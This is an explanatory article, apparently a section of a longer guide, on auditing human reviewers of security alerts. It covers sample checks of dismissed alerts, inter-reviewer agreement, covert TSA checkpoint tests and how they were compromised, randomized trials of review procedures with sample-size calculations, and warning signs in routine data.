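In the million-session example, the reviewer catches about 77 genuine alerts over ten days and dismisses 9,010 alerts, of which 0.15% are genuine. The reviewer misses 15% of genuine alerts, but a sample of 300 dismissed alerts would contain none of them 64% of the time. If the sample contained none, there could still be as many as 90 genuine alerts among the dismissals, so the hit rate could be as low as 46%.

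Auditors can find more misses with the same effort by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. For example, they could draw half the sample from the 10% of dismissed alerts with the highest detector scores and half from the rest. They would then need to weight each sampled alert by the number of dismissals it represents to estimate the total number of misses. They also need independent evidence, such as a phone call to the account's owner.

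### Two reviewers on the same cases

Having two people judge the same alerts separately reveals errors without an answer key. Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10% of alerts, their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be much higher, because they may also both be wrong on alerts where they agree.

High agreement is easy to reach when both reviewers dismiss nearly everything. Two people who each escalate a random 10% of alerts would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

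kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two reviewers who agree on 90% of alerts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The comparison can also give an estimate of the hit rate. Suppose that in ten days each reviewer escalates 76 alerts that investigators confirm as genuine, and 65 of these are the same alerts. The first reviewer caught 65 of the 76 that the second caught, so the first reviewer's estimated hit rate is 86%. This estimate is too high if both reviewers miss the same difficult cases, and it requires a second reading of about 10,000 alerts.

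### Covert tests at American airports

An unannounced drill can show what happens after the reviewer's verdict, because it begins with a staged event and continues until somebody acts or fails to act. None of the methods above shows this, so they would not have revealed that Target's team in Minneapolis would take no action on an escalated alert.

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, the department's internal watchdog, ran tests of this kind at airport checkpoints in 2015. Roth (2015) told a Senate committee in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that auditors without special training had tested eight airports. They tested the checkpoint as a whole and found failures of technology, procedure and people.

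The failure rate in the undercover DHS tests of US airport security is classified. The widely repeated figure of 67 failures in 70 tests comes from officials who spoke to ABC News (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). In one test, a metal detector correctly raised an alarm, but the officer who then searched the tester missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

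ABC News described the testers as "Red Teams" working at dozens of airports, which doesn't match Roth's account. The head of TSA had argued in 2013 that such teams were "super terrorists" with inside knowledge of its procedures, but that would be a weak explanation for missing items carried by untrained auditors.

If the checkpoints did miss 67 of 70 test items and the tests were independent, their detection rate for such items was at most about 11%. Seventy tests are enough to show that a review fails badly, but showing that it misses only 1% of threats would take far more.

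Later rounds also found weaknesses. The inspector general's office published a summary of tests at 20 airports but gave no failure rates (DHS OIG, 2017). A source told ABC News that TSA had failed more than half the tests and that 80% was "in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). This may be an improvement on 2015, but both figures are unofficial and the later tests may have been easier. In *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, Bumgardner (2019) said that the office's findings since 2014 agreed with TSA's own tests, and that TSA's procedures were often vague or open to interpretation. In *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (DHS OIG, 2022), the office again found failings in people, procedures and equipment.

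The 79% success rate in Europe doesn't show that European screeners are better, because it covers only items hidden in baggage, while some of the American testers hid items under their clothes. Difficulty also has a large effect. At the European airport, the odds of finding an item in the most complex tests were about one-eighth of those in the simplest, so a screener who found 90% of the easy items would find about half of the hard ones. A drill's pass rate can be compared with last year's only if the two drills were equally difficult.

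### Keeping a drill secret and acting on the result

Staff who know a test is coming can spoil it. DHS OIG (2006) confirmed that officials at San Francisco's airport had tracked testers on foot and by surveillance camera, then warned the screeners. DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) examined a warning sent in 2006. According to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009), the warning described the testers' appearance and methods. TSA's former head called it a mistake, but the inspector general disputed that.

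Tests can also stop being secret without anyone intending to cheat. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) used results from more than 15,000 tests to compare those run by airports' own TSA staff with the same tests run by visitors from headquarters. At passenger checkpoints, the local teams reported higher detection rates in all three six-month periods. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

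A separate TSA office used better methods. It chose airports at random, told the local director just before the tests began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round. It also decided before testing which results it would exclude, such as those from an officer who had already seen the same item, so that nobody could drop inconvenient results later.

A security team could adapt this by staging a login to a test account and timing each step until someone locks the account. OpenAI's replay of its July incident tested the detector but not the staff. The drill needs to end safely, for example by having a colleague who knows about it take the call that would otherwise go to the police.

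Weaknesses found by testing can remain unresolved. According to GAO, TSA's testers had submitted nine weaknesses to a new process since 2015, and by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them. It sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office should start. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the inspector general issued another classified report on checkpoint tests in November 2025. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA's leaders, and nearly five months later the inspector general was still waiting for TSA's response.

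### A fair trial of a written procedure

Seeded alerts can show how well reviewers do with a procedure, but not whether they would do worse without it. That takes a comparison:

1. Someone other than the procedure's author collects genuine alerts and false alarms, and fixes the answer key before anyone sees the results.
2. The organisation randomly assigns reviewers to work with the procedure or in their usual way. Both groups get the same alerts, the same information and the same training time.
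3. For every alert, the organisation records the verdict and the time taken.
4. It compares the hit rate, the false-escalation rate and the time, and reports all of them.

A test of the procedure could assign alerts at random, so that each reviewer uses the procedure on some and not on others. This keeps differences between reviewers from affecting the comparison, but reviewers who have learned the procedure may keep using it on alerts they are supposed to review without it. This design works best for a procedure that software can switch on and off, such as a form that requires evidence for each answer.

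A higher hit rate alone would not show that the procedure improves judgement. If the hit rate rises from 75% to 85% but the false-escalation rate also rises from 12% to 20%, sensitivity (*d′*) barely changes, from 1.85 to 1.88. The procedure has then mainly made reviewers more willing to escalate.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 75% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group must judge about 250 genuine alerts:

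*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.10² ≈ 247

The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but verdicts from the same person tend to be correlated, since a careless reviewer is likely to misjudge many alerts. The correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of genuine alerts per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same person. With 25 genuine alerts per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, each group needs about 550 judgements, or 22 reviewers. The login experiment had about that many people in each group, so a university or a large company could run such a trial. Detecting an increase in false escalations from 10% to 15% would take about 680 false alarms per group, before the same correction.

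A test set with equal numbers of genuine and false alerts saves time, but genuine alerts are far more common in it than in real work. If the procedure does well on this test, the organisation should check it again by adding a few test alerts to the live queue.

### Warning signs in routine data

Routine records can show where testing is most urgent, such as where a reviewer dismisses nearly every alert. If about 9 in 1,000 alerts are genuine, as in the million-session example, a reviewer who escalates only 2 in 1,000 has a hit rate of at most 22%. A reviewer who dismisses 90% may be doing well, because the remaining 10% could include every genuine alert.

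Very short reviews are another sign that the review may not be working. The volunteers in the login experiment typically spent 16 to 23 seconds on each alert, using only a record and a playbook. If the procedure requires a phone call to the owner, a dismissal after ten seconds with "owner confirmed" in the record needs an explanation. A minimum review time would not help much, since reviewers could leave the alert open longer.

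Wide differences in how often reviewers escalate alerts matter if the reviewers receive similar alerts, which the organisation can ensure by assigning them at random. Some variation is due to chance. Among reviewers who would each escalate 10% of alerts in the long run, most would escalate between 4 and 16 of their first 100 and between 81 and 119 of their first 1,000. If one reviewer escalates 50 of 1,000 and another escalates 200, they must be using different cut-offs or interpreting the evidence differently. The organisation can't tell from the records which of them is right, but it can find out by giving both the same seeded alerts, whose correct answers it already knows.
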